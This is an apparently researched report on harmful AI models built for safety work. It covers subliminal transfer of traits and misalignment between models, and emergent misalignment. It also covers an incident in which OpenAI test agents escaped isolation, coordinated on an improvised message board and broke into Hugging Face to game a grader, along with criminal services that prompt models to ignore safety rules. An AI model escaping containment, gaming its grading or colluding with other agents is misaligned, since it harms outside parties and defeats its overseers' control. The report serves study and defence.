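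*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect but found that it varied by model and trait. After training on output from a teacher prompted to love Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% after training on an ordinary model's output. Gemma3-4B showed a weaker effect and Ministral-8B almost none. For some traits the effect reversed, and Qwen named dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favored them.

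Reading the data would not have exposed the trait. A simple classifier was barely better than guessing at distinguishing the numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones.

### Why a common starting point matters

The theoretical argument starts with two identical models. Training gives the teacher its trait by changing its weights by a small amount $\delta$. This also shifts the teacher's output on unrelated tasks by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its weights change by:

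$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer unless the teacher's change has no visible effect on the task.

Suppose the trait changed two of the teacher's weights by 3 and −1 tiny units, and that raising the first weight by one unit shifts the model's choice of numbers by 1, while raising the second shifts it by 2. The teacher's output then shifts by 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. Training the student to match this shift raises both of its weights, the second twice as much as the first. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but overall the student ends up slightly closer to the teacher.

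A student built on a different model has a different $J$, so the same text moves its weights in directions unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers in the teacher's replies destroys the effect, which suggests that the signal is in patterns specific to the model.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the argument's guarantee covers only the student's first step, while real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence that the pull can last longer, but the evidence comes from small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

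*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific mechanism for language models. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and the student learns nearly the same direction from the numbers. Undoing that shift in the student removed more than half of the trait. Different models represent ideas along different directions, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

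### What students learn from a misaligned teacher

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made misaligned teacher models by fine-tuning copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful advice or critiques about medicine or sport. The teachers then answered ordinary requests on many subjects, and an AI judge removed the answers that looked misaligned. Student models learned either from the remaining text or from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token.

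The table shows how often the students gave coherent but misaligned answers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

| Training material | Teacher's text | Teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered answers to ordinary requests | 57.6% | 71.5% |
| Solutions to maths problems | 25.6% | About 30% |

The maths results are better evidence of subliminal learning, although the rates are lower. Some of the ordinary requests were for advice or critiques, so the judge may have missed some subtly bad answers. Maths solutions leave much less room for such answers. In another test, the students trained on correct solutions from the original maths collection, with the teacher supplying only its probabilities, and still reached 21.8%. Fine-tuning alone can weaken safety training, so the teacher may not account for the whole rise.

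Misalignment also passed from the teacher when students wrote their own practice answers and the teacher only scored each token, which left no teacher-written text to filter.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained an agent to delete files and accounts, had it plan safe tasks, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. They then trained a student on the remaining plans. In a simulated environment, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format. The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete things, so the training mainly changed what they did when instructions were unclear.

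Conditional behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned only from the teacher's number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's. In another experiment, students of a cheating teacher tried to hack a chess environment in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. When they had only the teacher's text, the French habit passed more weakly and needed 50 times as much data.

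### Where the effect seems to stop

Most of this evidence comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that animal preferences no longer passed between models when all of a model's weights were trained. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training. The deletion and chess experiments used LoRA, so they don't show whether training all the weights would pass on the same habits.

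The evidence on unrelated models is mostly reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues transferred better letter-counting from one Qwen model to a copy of it, but a Nemotron model trained on the same teacher's text did not improve. Dang and colleagues saw some apparent transfer from Llama to Qwen. Qwen chose a destructive action first 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2%, but the rate ranged from 3.6% to 37.4% across the three training runs. A Llama student whose teacher had learned only random harmless tasks showed a larger rise, so the format of the plans could explain the result.

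A harmful model from the same family as the student is therefore the riskiest one to use for generating training data, and it is often unnecessary. Subtracting scores or weights requires closely matched models, but training text can come from a model in any family. UniDetox is a special case because it selects passages that push the student away from the toxic model.

The theoretical argument concerns output that the student learns to imitate. A defender instead receives attacks as input and learns to write safe replies. Training on attacks should therefore carry less risk than training on a harmful model's answers, though none of these experiments tested that difference.

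### When a harmful model is worse than intended

Developers may also underestimate how harmful their instrument is, because training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can produce many others. This is called emergent misalignment. For example, the GPT-4o copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice went on to suggest robbing a bank.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a broader set of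 questions chosen in advance.

A refusal test would probably miss the problem, because the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned, and the helpful-only GPT-4o behaved similarly. Betley and colleagues say that fine-tuning for red teaming, a common practice, could cause broad misalignment, but they describe no experiments with a trained attacker.

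Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. Stopping just before it appeared preserved 93% of performance on the coding task on average, but only 75% in one case. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was still getting better at the coding task as its misalignment grew.

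Another approach is to fine-tune the model while blocking the internal features linked to misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that this reduced misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned when training went on long enough.

Evidence on reversing the damage is mixed. Askin and colleagues brought misalignment close to zero by fine-tuning on good answers, even when the answers were for a different kind of task. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that apparently rapid recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length. A short round of good examples may therefore not make a harmful model safe to reuse.

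### One model as attacker and defender

Shared weights are a more direct channel than text, because a model trained with Self-RedTeam is both the attacker and the finished defender.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured how far these two roles conflict in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by comparing the directions in which each role's training would move the shared weights. The average over 500 episodes was −0.008, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite directions. This conflict is too consistent to be chance, but it is very small. The measurement covers only interference during training, so it doesn't establish whether the finished defender can still attack.

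No one is known to have measured this leftover attack skill in Self-RedTeam or a similar system. A developer could measure it by prompting the model to attack a separate model before and after self-play, then comparing the success rates. The developer should also repeat the test on a copy of the model with its refusals removed, because a model that refuses to write attacks may still be good at writing them.

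Using two models removes this channel. *Learning to Attack and Defend* freezes one model while training the other, so the defender learns from the attacker only by training against its attacks.

### From small experiments to deployed models

No known report describes a deployed model that became harmful through contact with a deliberately harmful one. The misaligned students described above were experimental copies, and in most cases one teacher supplied all their training material. Companies train their products on much larger and more varied data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such data could strengthen the transfer if some of it overlaps with the trait, but they did not test this. The closest evidence Askin and colleagues cite comes from a production training pipeline, where filtering out episodes of cheating did not remove the misalignment that followed.

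### Checks before and after training

The simplest precaution is to generate training data with a harmful model from a different family than the model being protected. If the two share a base model, different later training is probably not enough to prevent harm from passing between them. Blank and colleagues compared two OLMo models with the same base but different later training, and each model's internal directions still helped predict the other's text. A developer therefore needs to know which base model the harmful model and the protected model each came from.

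Filtering is still worthwhile because it removes openly harmful examples, but it can't guarantee that the rest are safe. Dang and colleagues added an AI auditor to their keyword filter, but it removed one plan out of 1,200 and the students remained just as destructive. The keyword filter had already discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, depending on the run, and Dang and colleagues suspect that the choice of surviving tasks may have carried some of the signal. Rewording the examples doesn't guarantee safety either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases strongly passed on two of the five animal preferences tested.

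Developers therefore need to test the protected model's behaviour after training, including in situations that resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked it to answer as a Python string. Similar prompts still drew misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples.

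Even the standing instructions at the start of a conversation can affect a student model's answers. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the instructions used in training, and in 13% when given no instructions.

A single clean training run doesn't show that harm won't pass to the student. Dang and colleagues trained three Llama students with the same setup except for the random seed, which also changed which plans passed the filter. On unclear tasks, the students chose a destructive action first 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8% of the time.

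## Have such models leaked, escaped or been turned to harm?

The public record includes a drug-design system that researchers ran in reverse, a toxic model released for anyone to download, and a break-in by OpenAI models that the company was testing with lowered safeguards. No theft of an attacker model or a helpful-only model has been publicly confirmed. The break-in is the most serious and best-documented case, but OpenAI hadn't built those models to be hostile, so it is limited evidence about deliberately harmful models.

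### Running a safety tool backwards

Reversing the sign of the steering strength in DExperts would push text towards toxicity. In 2022 Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of reversal with software that designs medicines. In simplified form, the software scored each molecule it proposed like this:

$$\text{score} = \text{usefulness} - \lambda \times \text{predicted toxicity}$$

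$\lambda$ sets the size of the toxicity penalty. Urbina and colleagues rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it, which amounts to changing the minus sign to a plus. Suppose a promising drug rates 6 for usefulness and 1 for toxicity, while a poison rates 5 and 9. With $\lambda = 1$, the drug scores 5 and the poison scores −4. After the change, the drug scores 7 and the poison scores 14.

In under six hours, the altered system produced about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, therefore treats the experiment as evidence that such a system is easy to redirect, but not that the molecules were as toxic as predicted. Urbina and colleagues published the result as a warning and withheld the operational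 details.

The drug-design system was an ordinary research tool, and reversing it worked because it already contained a model of toxicity. An anti-expert contains something similar, but an attacker would gain little by reversing DExperts, because the anti-expert already writes toxic text by itself. Researchers have also shown that a small unsafe model can be used to weaken a larger safe one. These are all demonstrations by researchers, so they are good evidence that reversal is possible but don't show how often criminals attempt it.

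### Releasing a harmful model to the public

GPT-4chan is the clearest case of someone building a harmful model, using it on real people and giving it away. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and abuse. He then had bots post the model's output on the board without telling its users. By his account, the bots made more than 30,000 posts within a few days.

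Hundreds of researchers signed a public letter of condemnation organised by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University. The signatories accepted that training a model on toxic text can have scientific value. They objected to releasing the model's output on a public forum where people didn't know a machine had written it. Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, at first left them up but switched off the online demonstration. It later blocked downloads, but this didn't affect copies people had already made.

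GPT-4chan was technically much like the toxic GPT-2 of 2021, but their makers used them differently. There is little doubt about what happened with GPT-4chan, but its effect on readers is much less clear because the board was already full of similar posts. Kilcher hadn't built it to protect another model, so it shows the danger of releasing such a model more than the danger of using one for safety research.

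Jinx, the helpful-only model that Zhao and Dong released for safety research, is a closer match. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that Jinx's 32-billion-parameter version was often severely misaligned. Its answers to the eight standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment suggested dangerous or criminal actions and expressed a wish for world domination. It also sometimes invented instructions telling it to ignore human laws and values. People who downloaded Jinx expecting a model that would simply not refuse requests may therefore have got a misaligned one.

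Nobody can track what people do with weights they run on their own computers, so the public record can't show how often released models cause harm. The extra harm from any one release is also hard to isolate, because users can remove the refusals from most open-weight models themselves.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident began during a routine test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had "reduced cyber refusals". The tests ran in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet.

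On 8 July, agents in these tests, each a copy of a model working on its own task, got past the barriers and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, the company that had hosted GPT-4chan. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code on one server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

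Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models, datasets and applications the company hosts for the public. The company also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. It reported the attack to law enforcement and was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data.

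The agents also used four accounts on four other services, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected. Nothing OpenAI has said suggests that the models' weights left the company. The agents acted on outside systems while the models kept running on OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI invited METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

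METR took no payment, but its evidence has limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. Sol made several errors that the investigators took some time to notice. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out.

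The break-in also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. With its help, investigators worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that Hugging Face says would usually take days.

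### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access. | Training and testing continued. |
| 27 June | Monitoring software flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
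| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared software service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | Monitoring software flagged unusual use of internal accounts. | OpenAI began stopping the tests, connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced this on 21 July. |

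The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Their repairs erased the board, but agents had built a new one by the end of 8 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

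These failures were mostly human and procedural. The monitoring software raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff correctly identified the source, but they treated the alarm as a sign of odd behaviour during a test rather than a sign that the barriers around the test were failing.

### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

After the incident, OpenAI checked several of the safeguards on its public products and concluded that the safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The ones it checked differ in how much they reveal.

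The filters that screen hacking requests would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers, because the test requires the kind of work the filters are meant to stop. Leaving the filters on would probably have prevented the break-in, but it would also have prevented OpenAI from measuring what the models could do.

In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI supplies with Codex, its coding agent, cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. The models' weights didn't change, so the behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the test. Tests on this scale still need more protection, because a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that joined the attack would leave about seven, although so few might never have found one another.

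OpenAI also replayed some of the agents' actions through a second model that reviews risky steps before a coding agent takes them. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried. Unlike a filter on hacking requests, such a reviewer could in principle allow an attack on the practice target but block one on a real company.

Another safeguard is to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already did this for much of its training and internal coding work, but not for these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system available in early July may have been worse.

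OpenAI ran all of these checks itself, knowing what to look for. METR thought the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside the scope of its investigation.

### How much did the missing refusals matter?

The two models in this incident were closest to stripped models, because OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off filters to measure their abilities, but METR's understanding is that neither was a helpful-only model or a model organism. They were also not anti-experts or red-team generators. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with its safeguards on.

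Some security experts thought the models had simply followed instructions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the model "was doing what it was asked". *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, an essay published before the full reports, disagreed because ExploitGym's public instructions limit both the target and the method. METR later confirmed that the agents were allowed to use only one specified weakness in each target and were told that other approaches would fail.

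The agents' reasoning is also evidence that they were not following orders. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. One had decided that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI mainly blames the way the models pursued their tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

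Earlier training had made this worse. OpenAI found cases in which the research model had earned rewards by breaking out of its assigned task, for example by copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. The model also probed systems outside its task more often as one of its training runs progressed.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym marks answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the right answer to any task without solving it. But they believed that the marking software would also check how they had got the answer, so they looked for a way to make their cheating seem legitimate. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

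Missing refusals may still have contributed. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, and some broader misalignment followed. Training on the same amount of harmless data did not have this effect. The misalignment decreased when the researchers also trained the models on a written account of how a helpful-only model should behave. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could assist users better, which would be worrying in an agent inside a test environment.

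OpenAI's accounts do not contain enough information to separate these causes. OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained and used the research model from METR's report. The 95-to-5 split does not show that the research model was more prone to attack than Sol, because it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI ran. A direct test would repeat the evaluation with only the refusals restored. But the models might then decline the hacking tasks at the start, in which case the test would not show what they do when a task turns out to be impossible.

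The incident is therefore strong evidence that capable models can do real damage when a developer tests them with lowered safeguards and weak containment, but it does little to show that removing refusals makes a model inclined to attack others.

### Two incidents at outside testers

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents, both during tests that other organisations were running on its models.

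One case took place at the UK AI Security Institute, which had told agents to break into a simulated network. The institute had switched off the filters on hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

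In one of its two events, Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The server didn't work as intended, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It had told the agents which systems to attack but not what they could and couldn't do on the internet, and it considers this omission a possible cause.

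The other incident happened at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The name of a fictional target matched a real website's address, and a model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. It then found and used login details for the site. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data but had not finished its review.

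The Irregular case looks like an accident rather than an escape. The model attacked what it took to be its assigned target, and it didn't have to get past any barrier to reach it. A model that was safer in every other respect could have done the same, because attacking that target was the task. The institute's case is closer to the Hugging Face break-in, since Sol went outside the simulated network to complete its task. Both cases are well documented, but neither caused damage on the scale of that break-in.

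### Theft, and what criminals use instead

No known public report confirms that anyone has stolen an attacker such as GPT-Red or a developer's helpful-only model. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company might not notice a theft or might choose not to disclose it. Victims of an attack that used a stolen model would also struggle to identify the model. Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect the attack to its own agents.

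Criminals can already buy access to "uncensored" AI services, and recent investigations suggest that at least some run on ordinary commercial or open models. One service, Kriminal, charges up to $99 a month and denies being a jailbroken version of another company's product. Researchers at the security firm ThreatDown found that it is one, Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Kriminal's code lists Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as its main engine. The service also identified itself as Grok 4 when the researchers asked, though this is weaker evidence because chatbots can be wrong about which model they are.

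Kriminal adds instructions to every request, telling the model to ignore its safety rules. It is a prompted model, so its operators didn't need to alter or steal any weights. Its code also lists Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but the evidence that it uses Claude is weaker, because the code doesn't show how Kriminal got access and the service's answers didn't confirm the use.

Another service, Luciferus, appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026. Its seller claims it runs on a private model with 120 billion weights. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security firm Sophos could not verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that the service is built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. When Sophos asked for simple malware, Luciferus supplied code, which the researchers did not run. Sophos thinks many similar services probably rely on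 altered open models or special instructions, because building a new model takes a lot of money and expertise.

Two services are too few to rule out that others use stolen models, but they suggest that a criminal who wants help with fraud or simple malware has little need to steal one. Someone who wants the most capable model available has more reason to steal. A service that depends on a jailbreak can stop working when the vendor fixes the weakness, as Markovic points out, while one that runs on its own copy of the weights can keep working indefinitely. Someone who stole a helpful-only version of a leading model could also run it indefinitely, and would have abilities that open models don't yet offer.

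## How should their weights be secured, and who should have access?

A thief can sometimes gain a harmful model's capabilities without stealing the full model. Its training data, a list of attacks that worked, a small add-on or a good description of the method may be enough, and all of these are easier to copy than a large set of weights.

### What there is to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), prioritises protecting weights because they contain the results of a developer's spending on data, research and computing. Someone who obtains them can run the model cheaply and without monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than most other secrets, because those of a leading model take up terabytes, which gives the developer a fair chance of noticing or slowing an attempt to copy them.

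Output limits take advantage of this by capping how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model. If a file has size $S$ and the cap is $B$, copying it takes at least:

$$t = \frac{S}{B}$$

The table uses a cap of one megabyte per second and assumes that each weight takes up two bytes.

| Item | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DetoxiGen's toxic virtual tokens | 0.26 MB | Under a second |
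| 10,000 attacks of 2,000 characters each | 20 MB | 20 seconds |
| The toxic GPT-2 Large | 1.5 GB | 26 minutes |
| A stripped model with 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 39 hours |
| A leading model | 2,000 GB | 23 days |

With this cap, security staff would have about three weeks to notice the theft of the largest model, but almost no time to notice the theft of the virtual tokens or the attacks.

How much damage a thief can do with a small file depends on what else the thief has. DetoxiGen's virtual tokens work only with the model that Niu and colleagues trained them for. If that model is public, the thief needs nothing more, but if it is private, the tokens are useless by themselves. A thief can use a list of successful attacks without having a model, by pasting them into any product whose developer hasn't fixed the weakness. The list loses value as newer models become more resistant to the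 attacks. Some harmful training data keeps its value for much longer. If a helpful-only model writes accurate answers about chemical weapons to train a filter that blocks them, those answers stay dangerous after the filter is finished.

The recipe for building a harmful model is the hardest part to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. This knowledge sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and it can leak through a casual conversation or a conference talk. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the part they need.

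It is too late to keep the training methods for many harmful models secret. The method for making the toxic GPT-2 is public and needs very little computing power. OpenAI has also described in some detail how it trained GPT-Red. A rival who wanted to copy GPT-Red would still lack the training scenarios, the computing power and the GPT-5.5 weights that GPT-Red's training started from.

### Does a harmful model need more protection than an ordinary one?

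The argument for protecting the ordinary and helpful-only versions of a model equally is that safeguards are easy to remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. People have already shared thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards. Someone who steals the ordinary version of a leading model could therefore soon remove its safeguards too, so a developer gains little by guarding the helpful-only version more carefully than the ordinary one.

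The case for greater protection is that stealing a ready-made harmful model saves the thief the work of making one. This matters most when the thief is unskilled, or when the developer has used a defence such as AntiDote to make harmful fine-tuning harder. Casper and colleagues think such defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough to deter people.

A model trained to attack other models may also have skills that an ordinary model would lack even with its safeguards removed. For example, GPT-Red outperformed GPT-5.5 on hard scenarios, and few thieves could afford the computing used to train it.

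Even an employee who can't access the weights can prompt the helpful-only version of a model to get answers that the ordinary version would refuse to give. Restricting use is also easier for a harmful model. RAND points out that companies must keep commercial models available online, which limits how far they can isolate them, but no customer needs access to an anti-expert or to GPT-Red.

A model stripped of its safeguards needs the same weight security as the model it came from, plus stricter rules about who can use it. A model trained as an attacker needs those stricter rules too, and it also needs stronger weight security if its training gave it skills that would be expensive to reproduce.

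### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then used the experts' views to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND assigns each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks.

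RAND doesn't place deliberately harmful models on this scale, so the last column below is a judgement based on how capable each model is and how easily a thief could get something similar elsewhere.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Harmful model that might belong there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The toxic GPT-2 of 2021 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | A small attacker trained from an open-weight model |
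| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | A strong open-weight model with extra training in a dangerous subject, such as OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A frontier attacker such as GPT-Red, or the helpful-only version of a leading model |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A future attacker that could break into well-defended systems no other model could |

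The toxic GPT-2 barely needs level 1, because anyone could rebuild it in an afternoon. RAND similarly says that individual copies of public models are not worth securing. GPT-Red is expensive to rebuild, belongs to only one company, and would be useful to spies and criminals. It would need at least level 3, since the experts largely agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Level 4 fits better, because a state agency has an obvious use for a model that can make other companies' AI agents leak data.

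Companies may struggle to reach that level. The two highest levels of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' parallel scale for protecting recipes can require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to bring American AI systems up to the highest level, which suggests they are some way short of it.

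The ratings are also from 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. In July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face took only 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator-level access to a group of machines. OpenAI now warns that attackers may start using such groups of agents themselves. A small criminal gang with strong agents could then do what once took a much larger team, so the levels in the table are best treated as minimums.

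### Controls on copies and people

RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way for attackers to bypass the main defences. The easiest control is therefore to keep very few copies of a harmful model, and none on laptops or in ordinary backups. Storing it apart from production models, with its own access list, means that a password stolen from the product team won't open it. Separate storage also makes it harder to deploy the harmful model by mistake.

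Requiring two people to approve any copy, transfer or change protects against a single bribed or careless employee. It doesn't help if the two are working together, or if the second person approves everything out of habit.

Most people who work with a harmful model don't need to read its weights. According to RAND, a developer can let them use the model through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. The interface can also record who sent each prompt and what the model wrote. These logs help investigators, but they accumulate successful attacks and dangerous answers, so they need the same protection as the training data.

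Deleting the model after use removes the risk of theft if the developer also deletes everything someone could use to rebuild it. A developer using RESTA could easily make the mistake of deleting the harmful copy but keeping the safety vector. The vector is the difference between the chat model and that copy, so someone with the vector and the chat model could reconstruct the harmful copy.

Deleting the weights makes sense when a method needs the harmful model only once. UniDetox, for example, has no further use for its toxic GPT-2 XL after the model has helped generate the training passages. There is more reason to keep an attacker model. OpenAI continued the GPT-Red training with GPT-6 Astra, and a company can also use an old attacker to test whether later models have lost their resistance. Keeping a single encrypted copy offline between projects would preserve most of that benefit.

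### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face break-in

Protecting weights from thieves doesn't stop a model from causing damage while it runs. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents reached other companies' systems, though there is no sign that the weights left OpenAI's computers. The agents got out through a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages.

OpenAI now requires risky model code to run inside virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. Two layers of network controls surround this code, one at the virtual machine and one across the wider group of computers. The benefit of a second layer depends on whether the two can fail for the same reason. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that each layer fails independently, and $c$ is the chance that an attacker finds a route around both, the chance of an escape is:

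$$P = c + (1-c)\,p_1 p_2$$

Suppose two layers of security each fail 5% of the time, independently of each other. Both then fail in 0.25% of cases. If a shared service provides a way around both layers in 2% of cases, the overall failure rate rises to about 2.2%, nine times as high. Isolating or replacing shared services may therefore matter more than adding a third layer, and OpenAI says it is doing this. It is also barring high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and preventing workloads from changing their own network limits.

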